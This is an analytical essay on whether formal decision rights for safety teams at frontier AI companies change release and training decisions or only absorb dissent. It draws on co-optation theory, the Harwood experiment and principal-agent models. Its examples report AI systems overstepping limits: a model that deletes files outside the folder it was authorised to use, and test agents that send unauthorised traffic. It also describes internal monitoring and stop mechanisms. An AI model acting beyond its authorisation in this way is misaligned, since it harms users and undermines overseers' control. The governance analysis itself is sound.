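# Do Decision Rights for Safety Teams Change What AI Companies Do, or Only Absorb Dissent?

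## Decision rights and what would count as a changed outcome

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, employ staff who test those models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour nobody asked for. Some companies have also given these staff, or committees of senior safety people, a formal part in deciding what to train and release. A decision right is a recognised power to settle a question, not just to be heard on it. People disagree about whether such rights change what the companies do. Some expect them to hold back unsafe models, while others expect them mostly to turn people who might have fought a company's plans into participants in those plans.

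### Advice, veto and planning authority

Suppose a company plans to release a new model next Tuesday. The model carries out long computer tasks, and the safety team has found that in 3 of every 100 test tasks it does something the user had not authorised, such as deleting files outside the folder the user named. (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI cited a broadly similar fault when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.) The team objects to the release.

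Suppose a safety team that can only advise sends the chief executive a memo about a new model. The head of product replies that the previous model overstepped in 5 of 100 tasks, so the new one is an improvement, and that a rival will launch within the month. The chief executive decides, and may well side with the safety team. An executive who cannot judge the test results may follow the team's advice nearly every time. The team then has real authority, meaning effective control over what the company decides, while the executive keeps formal authority, the recognised right to decide. But the executive does not have to follow the team's next memo, or explain a decision to reject it.

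A veto is the right to refuse a proposal and so keep things as they are. If the safety team has a veto and uses it, the old model stays on sale on Tuesday. The product team then has to fix the fault, persuade the safety team, or ask the chief executive for an override, which is a superior's decision to proceed despite the refusal. The chief executive may grant it, but has to do so openly. A veto is limited because it only works on what other people propose. The team cannot use it to order a different design, and its turn to decide comes after the company has paid for the training and promised customers a date.

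Planning authority is the right to draw up the plan, target or release criteria that others must meet. In this version, the team wrote six months earlier that no model may be released unless it oversteps in fewer than 1 of 100 tasks on a named set of tests. The product team trained the model with that limit in mind, and on Tuesday there may be nothing left to object to. If the model still oversteps in 3 of 100, people will argue about whether the tests were fair, whether someone miscounted, and whether this launch deserves an exception. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that when a company fixes a stopping rule in advance, people still use discretion in defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. A team that writes the criteria while product managers run the tests and grant the exceptions may therefore control less than a team with a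 plain veto.

The ladder from advice to veto to planning authority is only a rough one, and a single body can have powers at several levels. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's safety leaders, has some planning authority because it approves the threat models. These are accounts of how an AI capability could lead to severe harm, and the company bases its danger thresholds on them. On a release, however, the group only makes recommendations. It may favour deployment, or ask for more evaluation or stronger protections, and its guidance then goes "to OpenAI Leadership for final decisions". The group also has only partial control over the rules. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, the group is one of seven parties that may propose changes to that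 document, and the legal department determines which updates it needs.

Vetoes and planning authority inside a company are also often loaned, meaning that a superior granted them and can take them back.

### The points at which a company can stop a model

A company can stop a model well before public release, the stage that outsiders see. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and other companies' rules divide it similarly.

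The earliest point at which a company can stop is the training run, which it can decline to start or halt partway. Executives and research leaders normally decide, though written rules may constrain them. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a "Critical" threshold for each danger it tracks. In cybersecurity, for example, a model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI went further and called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally, OpenAI wrote, the documentation would amount to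 a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the run is safe enough to proceed, though it called that standard aspirational.

The next stage is internal use, when employees put a model to work on the company's own code and research before any customer sees it. An Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios why this stage matters: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). In 2026, during limited internal use of a system built for long-running tasks, OpenAI staff observed failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, then built new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited access (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). It is less settled who should hold the decision right at this stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025)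 proposes a dedicated team to supervise internal deployment and a separate board to oversee it, which could demand background checks before staff get access.

The last decision is whether to release a model to the public. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Peters reported in The Verge in 2024 that the committee also has the authority to delay a launch until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

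Some companies commit to different responses depending on which safeguard falls short. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has committed to restricting a model's deployment if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and to pausing further development if it cannot reach the required level of security. It has a governance board of four senior officers to oversee this. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42 zero for naming an owner for each key risk, because it found no mention of risk owners.

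A company also needs the technical means to stop a model, which are separate from the right to do so. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, says OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off further model output in research work within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. A decision right determines who may give that instruction and whether anyone may override it.

The stage at which a safety team can intervene matters because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and the earlier ones may have made it inevitable. More than two dozen sources told Mills that by November 2026 people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. A team that can only veto public releases cannot decide either question.

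### Three views of what the rights do

On the first view, the binding view, a decision right works because its holder does not have to persuade anyone. Before a rocket launch, the director asks each station in turn, and a single "no-go" halts the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this example to distinguish a power to stop from a power to recommend stopping. Defenders of the binding view can add that even a right the chief executive may override makes it harder to proceed, because the executive must now reject a formal refusal instead of just leaving a memo unanswered.

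The absorption view focuses on what the company gains by granting decision rights. One possible gain is what sociologists call co-optation, bringing potential opponents into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to it. A researcher who might have resigned in public or gone to a regulator instead spends the year negotiating test thresholds. The company may also practise decoupling, keeping a formal structure for the legitimacy it brings while day-to-day work ignores it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of written commitments in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, though a document that guarantees nothing might still affect what people do from day to day.

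Critics made a similar charge about outsiders in November 2026, when OpenAI admitted embedded evaluators, assessors from other organisations with access to internal material. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the access, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported both positions. The assessors are not a safety team and have no veto, so the episode is evidence only about inclusion without authority.

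On the conditional view, decision rights bind when certain other conditions are met. Rosenbacke and colleagues list authority, information, independence and accountability, with time as a constraint on all four. Information and time are easy to underrate. Engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic from test agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A veto would have been of little use in May, because nobody yet knew there was something to refuse. The weakness of the conditional view is that whenever a veto fails, one can find some condition that was missing, so the view can be tested only if its holders name the conditions before they look at the cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues also concede that the theories behind their list do not establish that their proposed measures would work.

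The binding view and the absorption view can both be true of one team. Suppose a safety team holds a release veto and uses it twice in a year, and both times the company repairs the model before launch. The veto has changed what customers receive. Over the same year, the team's members, busy with release reviews and satisfied that they are winning them, stop asking whether the company should train the next model. A researcher who looked only at releases would correctly call the veto effective, but would miss that the company had also absorbed the team's dissent about training.

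### Changed outcomes and the missing comparison

A changed outcome is a release or training run that a company cancels, delays, limits or alters, and that would have gone ahead as planned if not for the decision right. A week's delay and the permanent loss of a product both count, so any record of changed outcomes needs to include their size. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it planned to make the model available soon but would at first limit its use for advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. In August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing other launches, and OpenAI had paused some work, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

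The second half of the definition is the difficult part. If a release slips by D₁ days when the safety team holds a veto, and would have slipped by D₀ days without one, the effect of the veto is D₁ − D₀. The company either granted the veto or did not, so nobody can observe both numbers for the same release.

Counting vetoes does not solve this problem. Suppose two companies each plan ten launches. At the first, the safety team vetoes three, but the chief executive would have held back two of those anyway, so the veto right changes one outcome. At the second, the team vetoes none, but the right changes four outcomes, because product managers know what the team would refuse and repair four models before anyone proposes a launch date. Economists can derive this kind of unused veto from a simple model of a proposer and a veto-holder. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number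 of stops as a score, since frequent stops may mean vigilant supervision or poor work earlier on, and they prefer to count decisions that changed after a challenge. Their measure is better, but it still misses the four repaired models, because nobody had to issue a challenge.

Comparing companies brings a different problem, because a company that grants its safety team a veto may already have cautious leaders who would delay more releases whatever the rules. The bias can also run the other way if a company grants the veto after an accident or under threat of resignations, since such a company may go on having more trouble than its rivals. Even within one company, a veto may affect who gets the job. An executive might give a post with a veto to someone agreeable and an advisory post to someone who spots more problems, so any difference in outcomes between the posts would partly reflect the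 people who hold them.

The most useful evidence is a record that people made before they knew how the decision would go, such as numerical criteria or dated objections. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that a challenge logged afterwards proves the company heard the dissent but leaves open whether the dissent could have changed anything.

### Five questions for each case

Since the missing comparison never turns up, each recorded case has to stand on circumstantial evidence. Five questions draw most of it out.

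1. Who objected? If safety staff raised the problem first, and before the decision, their part in it is easier to credit than if lawyers, customers or a product manager got there before them.
2. Who decided? A chief executive who agrees with a safety team's advice has exercised the executive's own right. The team may have had real authority over the result, but one agreement is thin evidence of it.
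3. Who could override? A refusal tells most when somebody had the power and the motive to set it aside and left it standing. The answer also shows whether the right was on loan.
4. What did stopping cost? Almost any company will delay a product that nobody is waiting for. OpenAI said that it bore a competitive cost when it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, without knowing whether rivals kept to comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The company was arguing for common industry standards at the time and had a reason to stress the cost, so a figure from someone else would be worth more.
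5. What other pressure pointed the same way? When OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators, it linked them to commitments it had made under a White House accord, and California sued the company at about the same time, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts. With a government, a court case and a safety argument all pushing in one direction, it is hard to say how much the safety argument did. Companies sometimes try to settle the point themselves. Anthropic said that it had decided on a six-week delay to the pretraining of new models independently of any safety incidents, on InfoCom's account. That rules out one pressure, if one takes the company's word for it, and leaves the part that its safety staff played still to establish.

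## The theory of co-optation

The absorption view comes from the theory of co-optation, which the American sociologist Philip Selznick set out in an article, *Foundations of the Theory of Organization* (1948), and applied to a long case in a book, *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He started from the fact that every organisation depends on people it does not control, some of whom can threaten it. One way leaders can respond is to bring such people into the organisation.

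### Formal and informal co-optation

Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation by what leaders give up. In formal co-optation, leaders publicly hand out seats, titles and duties, and with them a share of the responsibility for what the organisation does, but they keep making the decisions that matter. Leaders tend to do this when a group doubts their right to govern it, or when they need a convenient way to reach that group. A factory owner who sets up an elected committee of workers to run the canteen and pass on announcements gets some help with both problems. In informal co-optation, leaders share power itself. They let a group strong enough to hurt them shape policy in return for its support. They usually keep the bargain quiet, since admitting it would weaken their claim to be in charge.

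Formal co-optation is hard to control. Leaders need to give newcomers enough real work to make their involvement believable, but once the newcomers have that work and meet regularly, they may start to make decisions that the leaders meant to keep for themselves.

Later scholars have stressed two different parts of the theory, both present in Selznick's own case. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) treats co-optation as a way for leaders to invite others to share power while trying to preserve their own. *Missing in Action* (2015) focuses on Selznick's concern that interest groups deflect an organisation from its goals, and treats co-optation as one way of dealing with those groups.

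### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop a poor river valley in the American South. The agency built dams, sold cheap electricity and made fertiliser. Private power companies fought it, and its leaders could not assume that residents would welcome a federal agency. They adopted what they called a grass-roots policy of working through institutions that local people already knew.

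For the farm programme, those institutions were the state agricultural colleges. The colleges employed agents in each county to advise farmers, and the TVA paid the colleges to run its fertiliser programme through these agents. Harcourt Morgan, one of the TVA's three directors and a former president of the University of Tennessee, backed the arrangement. The colleges were also closely allied with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mostly represented better-off farmers. In Selznick's account, the colleges and the lobby became a constituency that the TVA depended on and that defended it in Washington.

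The electricity programme went ahead with the political support of the people whom the TVA co-opted, and in return they got substantial changes in what the TVA did. It had at first bought wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use, but under pressure from its agricultural staff it switched to buying as little as it could. It sided with the colleges against the Farm Security Administration, a federal agency that lent money to tenants and poor farmers. It also helped to keep the Soil Conservation Service, another federal rival of the colleges, out of the valley.

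Selznick found formal co-optation in the same agency. Farmers who tried out the fertiliser joined local associations, which did much of the administrative work while the county agents kept control. The colleges, unlike these associations, had their own staff and friends in Congress, and could have withdrawn. A safety team at an AI company is somewhere between the associations and the colleges. The company pays the team's members and owns the computers they use, but they are hard to replace and can take their knowledge to a rival or a regulator.

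One case cannot establish how much of the change in the TVA's policy came from inviting farm interests in. Morgan sat on the agency's board from the start, so those interests might have turned its policy in their favor without any bargain. *Power Plays*, a later history of the TVA that re-examines Selznick's book, explains the agency's early development through New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". If that is right, some of what the TVA seems to have given up through co-optation may have been lost in political conflict.

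### Giving the critic the plan

Selznick was mainly concerned with outside groups. John Kotter and Leonard Schlesinger applied the idea to employees in *Choosing Strategies for Change*, a 1979 Harvard Business Review article for managers. They listed co-optation, together with manipulation, among the ways to deal with staff who resist a change. The manager gives the resister an attractive role in designing or carrying out the change. Kotter and Schlesinger did not regard this as participation, because the initiators do not want the person's advice, "merely his or her endorsement". The tactic has since entered management teaching, and *Manipulation and Co-optation*, a textbook section, describes it as an attempt to buy off the leaders of a resistance group.

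In one of their examples, a division manager invited the company's vice-president for human relations, a close friend of the president, to help diagnose the division's problems. The vice-president was too busy to gather or analyse much information, so he had little influence on the diagnosis. But he sat in on the key meetings, which helped commit him to the solutions. The president disliked some of the proposals, but after talking to the vice-president he did not try to block them.

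The same thing can happen to a critic who does all the work. Suppose a safety researcher believes her company should not train its next model, and the chief executive asks her to write the limits the model must meet during training. She now has planning authority, and her position starts to change.

Once a safety lead is given the job of setting limits on a model's training, her question becomes how the company should train the model, and no longer whether it should train it at all. She could set limits so strict that no model would pass, but her colleagues would see what she was doing, and the chief executive could give the job to somebody else.

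Over the next five months she becomes committed to the plan. Product managers want to let the model overstep its instructions in 5 of every 100 test tasks, and she argues them down to 1. By the end the limit is partly hers, and if she still thought the training was intolerable within it, she would have to admit that she had spent five months on the wrong task. She may also have changed her mind for good reasons, after five months with the evidence, and an onlooker would have trouble telling the difference.

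Giving a safety team decision rights can also shift blame to it. If the model passes and later does serious damage, the chief executive can point out that it met the limit the safety team set. Experiments on delegation suggest that observers shift some blame to the person who made the choice. Selznick had seen that this is useful to leaders, since responsibility is what they share in formal co-optation.

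Finally, she has more to lose by objecting in public. If she resigns and goes to a newspaper, the reporter will ask why she wrote the plan. She would be attacking her own work and the work of the colleagues who negotiated it with her, and she would lose the chance to tighten the limits for the model after next.

This can also work against the chief executive. He asked for a numerical limit and put it in writing, so if the model oversteps in 3 of 100 tasks, he has to stop or break a limit that everyone knows he asked for. If he breaks it and something goes wrong, he will be blamed more than if he had never asked for one. Kotter and Schlesinger warned managers of related dangers. People who feel tricked may react badly, and a co-opted person may use the role to change the design in ways the manager did not want. Much depends on whether the researcher could have answered "do not train it", and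 on who can loosen the limit after she has written it.

### The Harwood experiment

The classic experiment on participation and resistance took place in 1947 at the Harwood company's pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and John French, a psychologist, published it as *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948). *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018) re-examines the study and adds the trade union's side.

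Managers changed the jobs of small groups of workers and set new piece rates, the payment for each unit of work. They told a control group of 18 pressers that competition made the change necessary, and took questions. A group of 13 folders chose representatives to help design the new job and its rate. In two more groups, of 8 and 7 folders, everybody took part.

The pressers held down their output and filed grievances about the rate, and 3 of the 18 left within 40 days. Coch and French reported no departures from the other groups over the same period. The two groups with full participation soon recovered their old speed and went on to work about 14 per cent faster than before the change. Coch and French broke up the control group after 32 days. Two and a half months later, they reunited the 13 remaining pressers for a second trial on a job of similar difficulty, this time with full participation,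 and the group quickly reached the target.

The second trial is better evidence than the first because it compares the pressers with themselves, though those who disliked the factory most had probably left by then. In the first trial, the pressers were an imperfect control group for the folders because the two groups did different work, and because Kurt Lewin, the psychologist who inspired the research, had already singled out the pressers as a close-knit group that restricted its output and turned on a member who produced too much.

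The workers could decide how to do the new job, and they helped set the rate. According to Desmond and Wilson, there is no sign that the researchers would have changed their aims if the workers had settled on a lower target, and pay did not rise to match the higher output. To explain the need for savings, the managers showed the participating groups two garments and said that one had sold in 1946 for twice what the other sold for in 1947. But consumer prices in the United States had risen by 17 per cent between June 1946 and March 1947. A worker at the meeting was much less likely to challenge the demonstration than a union official with figures for the industry.

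The factory had a union, which had won the right to negotiate piece rates at the end of 1946. William Gomberg, who headed its engineering section, later said that nobody had told the union about the experiment. Alfred Marrow, who ran the company, thought this improbable but conceded that there had been no announcement. Gomberg said that Coch offered to settle one dispute by either raising the rate or having the union cooperate with him, and that he refused cooperation "in which we work together to achieve his exclusive objective". Some workers later walked out, which Gomberg linked to anger over the experiments and Marrow attributed to a quarrel inside the union.

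French and his colleagues repeated the study in other Harwood plants and in Norway, where the unions were fully informed and Gomberg had no objection. These studies gave less support to the original hypotheses, and Desmond and Wilson suggest this may be why they received much less attention. Other statistical work points to a difference between taking part and having control. *Worker Participation and Productivity Meta Analysis* reports that participation is more strongly associated with higher productivity in firms that workers own and control than in conventional firms with participation schemes.

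Coch and French measured output, grievances and departures at Harwood, and by all three measures participation seems to have reduced resistance. They did not measure whether the new rates were fair, so the experiment cannot show whether the workers were right to resist. Burnes (2015), in *Understanding Resistance to Change*, highlights Coch and French's claim that resistance comes from the context of a change and not from the individual. A manager who takes this seriously has a reason to ask what is wrong with the change. If a company gives its safety staff a part in planning and their objections then decline, the plan may have improved, or the objectors may only feel better about it.

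### The official dissenter

Co-optation can also absorb dissent without persuading anyone. James Thomson, who had served in the State Department and the White House in the 1960s, gave an example in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, a 1968 article in The Atlantic. George Ball, the under secretary of state, doubted the war, and his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to state his case. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, the others could feel that they had given his side a full hearing, and the escalation went on. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. He reported that President Johnson used to say "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" when another doubter, Bill Moyers, arrived.

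The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) why an official dissenter loses power. Once everyone knows what he will say, they can discount it in advance. He also has to play his part as a member of the team, and so gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

Suppose 1 launch in 10 is unsafe. A reviewer who objects to every launch gives the chief executive no information, because the chance that a launch is unsafe is still 1 in 10 after she objects. A second reviewer objects to 90 per cent of unsafe launches and 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of 100 launches, she objects to 9 of the 10 unsafe ones and 9 of the 90 safe ones, so when she objects the chance is 1 in 2. If domestication leads her colleagues to believe that she objects because it is her job, they will discount her warnings as they would the first reviewer's and still put the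 chance at 1 in 10, however carefully she chooses her cases.

Murray Edelman, a political scientist, made a similar argument about poor people and public authorities in *The Language of Participation and the Language of Resistance* (1975). He held that the poor have few means of influence apart from the threat of disorder, and that they implicitly give up this threat when they accept a place in formal decision-making. The authorities can then conclude that they need not concede much. He added that taking part leads people to accept an organisation's dominant values. He thought that German laws putting workers' representatives into plant management had mainly made those representatives sensitive to the managers' financial problems. He gives no figures for this, and the representatives may have been responding to real financial problems rather than adopting the managers' values.

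Edelman's argument only partly fits safety staff. Like the poor people he wrote about, they lose leverage if they stop being willing to leave or speak out. But he also counted expertise and information among the ordinary sources of influence outside formal proceedings, and safety staff have plenty of both. He also accepted that formal bodies often settle disputes between rival elites. Senior researchers whom several companies would like to hire look more like those elites than like people on welfare.

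### Structures kept for show

A company can also set up a safety committee with no particular opponent in mind. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many offices and procedures because outsiders regard them as proper. A hospital or school that lacks the expected departments looks negligent and may lose money and support, whether or not those departments would improve its work. But the expected procedures often interfere with the work or contradict each other. Managers cope by decoupling the procedures from the work. They leave goals vague, avoid inspecting results closely, and trust that everyone is acting in good faith.

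Decoupling and co-optation can occur separately. Suppose an AI company creates a release committee because investors and regulators expect one, and the committee meets before each launch, but the sales department sets the launch date. This is decoupling, and the safety staff may be as angry as before. In co-optation, the staff change, or at least lose their freedom to object, and this can happen even when everyone fully follows the committee's rules.

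A structure that begins as a formality may not remain one, as Harwood shows. A few years before the piece-rate experiment, and before the factory had a union, the psychologists proposed a joint committee of workers and managers. Desmond and Wilson recount that top management first rejected it for fear that it would "stir up trouble", then agreed on condition that it did not discuss wages or hours. The committee started with small matters, such as a request for a daily minute of silent prayer for members of the military. Management eventually allowed five minutes a week. In time management consulted the committee on wages, overtime and holidays, subjects it had originally excluded, although consultation gave the committee only a right to be heard.

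### A test on 500 organisations

Case histories like the TVA's don't show how common such effects are. O'Toole and Meier (2004), in *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, looked for them statistically, using five years of performance data from 500 organisations. They studied public-sector networks, the outside bodies and people a public organisation regularly deals with. Most researchers had asked how managers could build such networks and what good they did, but O'Toole and Meier asked who benefited. They reasoned that if powerful outsiders influence an organisation, its results should improve most for the clients who were already better off, and their analysis supported this.

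The study therefore supports the part of Selznick's theory in which newcomers influence the organisation, but not the idea that joining always neutralises them. Its evidence covers results, so the bargaining that produced them has to be inferred. Five years of data make a fluke less likely, but nobody assigned the networks at random, and organisations with many well-off clients may both attract more influential contacts and serve those clients better for other reasons. The outsiders in the study also had resources of their own. This matters when applying the result to a safety team, because an AI company's product managers, whose work brings in the revenue, seem to resemble the advantaged clientele at least as much as the safety staff do.

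### What insiders gain

Defenders of participation reply that people who stay outside to keep a clear conscience don't know what the company is planning. A researcher in the planning group knows when the training run will start and which test results worried the engineers, while an outside critic often hears of a decision after the company has made it.

Participation also informs the people in charge. French wrote that management had been unaware of the workers' needs before the Harwood committee existed. Edelman, though suspicious of participation, accepted that the authorities learn from discussion how much deprivation people will bear before disorder becomes likely, and that they may restrain themselves as a result. A chief executive who learns that the safety team would resign over a certain kind of model may choose not to start training it.

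Insiders also find allies. An engineer who privately thinks the schedule is reckless is unlikely to call an advocacy group but may well tell a colleague on the safety team, and two people from different departments are harder to dismiss as people whose job is to worry. The farm interests in the TVA gained a great deal by working through allies within the agency.

This reply is strongest when the insider can still leave and speak out. Desmond and Wilson take a related distinction from the industrial-relations scholar Alan Fox. On a unitarist view, everybody in a firm shares the goal that management sets, and resistance is a sign of poor communication or bad leadership. On a pluralist view, groups in a firm have partly conflicting interests, and each needs its own representatives. A unitarist company will tend to treat a safety objection as something to clear up in a meeting, while a pluralist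 one can accept that the safety and product teams will go on wanting different things, and let the safety team hire its own experts and check the figures itself.

### Telling co-optation from influence

We would expect to see seats on a committee, contented members and a full calendar of meetings whether decision rights change what a company does or only absorb dissent. To tell which is happening, an observer needs facts that would differ between the two cases.

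Successive drafts of a safety limit can help show whether a safety team has influenced the company or been co-opted. If the safety team proposed a limit of 1 in 100 in March, and in September the limit is unchanged and the product team has reworked the model to meet it, the safety team has had influence. If the final limit is 5 in 100 and the safety team now defends it, something has changed the team's position. New test results would be a good reason for the change. If the team changed its view after being appointed to the planning group, with no new results, that looks much more like co-optation. Dated forecasts that the members wrote before they joined would help to settle which it was.

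One can also ask whether participants could refuse, and what happened to anyone who did. The workers at Harwood could choose how to reach higher output, but apparently they could not reject the goal itself. A safety team that can set any limit except one that stops training is in much the same position.

If a safety team has influence, the company should respond differently to grave objections than to mild ones. If it hears both politely and never changes the release date, the team probably has the role George Ball had, in which dissent is heard but doesn't affect decisions. A few such cases prove little, since the chief executive may have had good answers to those objections.

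Who the reviewers are and how much time they get also help show what an organisation wants from them. An organisation that mainly wants endorsement will look for someone respected, even if that person is too busy to read the data, like the vice-president in Kotter and Schlesinger's example. One that wants to hear about faults has to give its reviewers access to the model and several weeks to use it. Reviewers have less to bargain with if they have signed away the right to criticise the company after they leave.

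Last, an observer should ask which questions the team has influenced, and how much the leaders cared about them. The TVA's leaders gave way on land and farming but kept their electricity programme. A company might likewise accept every release limit its safety team proposes, even though this significantly delays products, but give the team no say in whether to train a larger model.

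## Economic models of delegated authority and vetoes

Selznick's theory concerns what leaders gain by bringing critics in. Economists have studied how a decision right changes what people do before anyone decides, such as how hard they look for problems and what they dare to propose. Their models are small, usually with two people and a few numbers, and economists built them to describe company divisions, legislatures and school boards. The models need some adaptation to apply to safety teams, and in places they fit poorly.

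### How hard a team looks

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal, who is in charge, and an agent who works for her. Suppose the principal is the chief executive of an AI company and the agent is its safety team. There are several possible plans for a new AI model, with different safeguards and customers. The plans look alike until somebody investigates them, and at least one is so bad that nobody would pick a plan at random. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both sides.

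The chief executive has probability E of learning what every plan is worth, and the team has probability e. Each can raise its own probability by putting more effort into the search. Her favourite plan is worth B to her, and the team's favourite is worth b to the team. Their preferences only partly agree, so the team's favourite is worth αB to her on average, and hers is worth βb to the team. The numbers α and β, which lie between 0 and 1, measure congruence, or how well one side's choice suits the other.

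If the chief executive keeps the authority to decide, she chooses her own favourite whenever she knows the plans. If she doesn't know them and the team does, she approves what the team recommends, because αB is better than nothing. With g_P(E) and g_A(e) for the costs of searching, the payoffs are:

Chief executive: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Team: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

The middle term in each line covers the cases in which the team has real authority without formal authority.

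The second line gives the team's incentive to search. When the chief executive keeps the right to decide, the team's findings matter only if she doesn't already know the plans. They are then worth b to the team, so the return to a little more searching is (1 − E)b. If she gives the team the right to decide, a team that knows the plans always gets b. A team that doesn't know them can still take her advice, which is worth Eβb on average. The return to a little more searching is then the difference, (1 − Eβ)b.

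With b = 1, E = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the team's return on looking for problems is 0.4 if the chief executive keeps authority and 0.7 if she gives it up. A team that expects her to overrule it has less reason to look for problems, so it finds fewer. The gap of 0.3 is the chance that she knows the plans, 0.6, times the 0.5 that the team loses when she chooses. If she and the team agreed completely, there would be no gap. This comparison holds E fixed, but in the full model she also searches less after giving up authority, which widens the gap.

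Delegating may leave the chief executive worse off even though the team works harder. Suppose B = 1 and search costs make e equal to the return just calculated. Before subtracting her own search costs, she gets 0.68 by keeping authority and 0.53 by delegating if α is 0.5. If α is 0.9, she gets about 0.74 by keeping authority and 0.81 by delegating. The team searches equally hard at both values of α, but she delegates only when its choices already suit her.

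Leaving aside effects on effort, Aghion and Tirole similarly expect principals to delegate decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the agent, and decisions on which they trust the agent. On this account, a company would more readily give its safety team the final say over a test procedure than over a flagship release.

### Telling the boss, and waiting for her to be busy

The team may also know something early on that would make the chief executive's own search easier, such as which plans are worth examining. If she keeps the right to decide, telling her makes her more likely to choose the plan she prefers, which is worth βb to the team, but less likely to need the team's recommendation, which is worth eb. The team therefore gains by telling her only if β is greater than e. In the example, β is 0.5 and e is 0.4, so it tells her. If β fell to 0.3, it would keep quiet. In the basic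 model, a team with the final say never loses by sharing what it knows, because she cannot use the information against it.

Overload shifts real authority towards the agent. Suppose the chief executive has four launches to think about, and E, her chance of being informed about any one of them, falls from 0.6 to 0.2. She then approves more of what other people recommend, and the safety team's return to searching doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Aghion and Tirole find that a principal benefits from taking on more subordinates than she can properly watch, because they can see that she is too busy to interfere but wouldn't believe a promise not to.

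Urgency has a similar effect. If a product will soon be obsolete, each week of checking costs a larger share of its profits, so the principal checks briefly or not at all. Aghion and Tirole note that an agent whose project suits only himself might therefore submit it late, though a shrewd principal would be suspicious of late proposals.

Both effects favour whoever brings the proposal, which in an AI company is often the product team. If a rival is launching in a week, a chief executive who has a finished release plan may approve it without reading the safety report. The same pressure would help the safety team if she had asked that team to write the plan, or if the release required its approval.

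Pay can also shift real authority. In an extension of the model, the agent receives a bonus when the principal makes a profit. The bonus gives the agent more reason to search and the principal less reason to check. If the bonus is worth more to the agent than his own favourite project, he always recommends the principal's favourite. A chief executive might therefore accept nearly all the advice of a safety team with valuable company shares, because the team now tells her what she wants to hear. Counting accepted recommendations would then overstate the team's influence.

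Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, questioned whether interference always discourages people. Their example is Apple under Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. His designers often described his interventions as motivating, because he kept their best ideas and threw out the worst. In the model, the agent finds an idea and the principal investigates what it would be worth to each of them. If their interests are close and the information is valuable, the agent wants the principal to investigate, since she may reject an idea that would have hurt them both. If she delegates the decision to the agent, she investigates no more than before, and may investigate less.

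Suppose the principal would uncover an idea's value with probability 0.6 if she kept the decision and 0.3 if she gave it up. By Orzach and Quist's equations, keeping it motivates the agent more if their measure of alignment is above 0.5, because 0.6 times that measure must exceed 0.3. A safety team may therefore work harder for a chief executive who reads its results closely and argues about them than for one who grants it a veto and stops reading. Aghion and Tirole's result is more persuasive when the two sides expect to disagree.

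### Loaned authority

Aghion and Tirole assume that a principal can permanently give away the right to make a decision, and suggest that a contract, a company's charter, custom or the law might make this possible. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy disputed this for decisions inside a firm. They argued that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so the subordinate's decision rights are "loaned, not owned". The boss can promise to leave the decision alone, but only her interest in being believed next time holds her to it.

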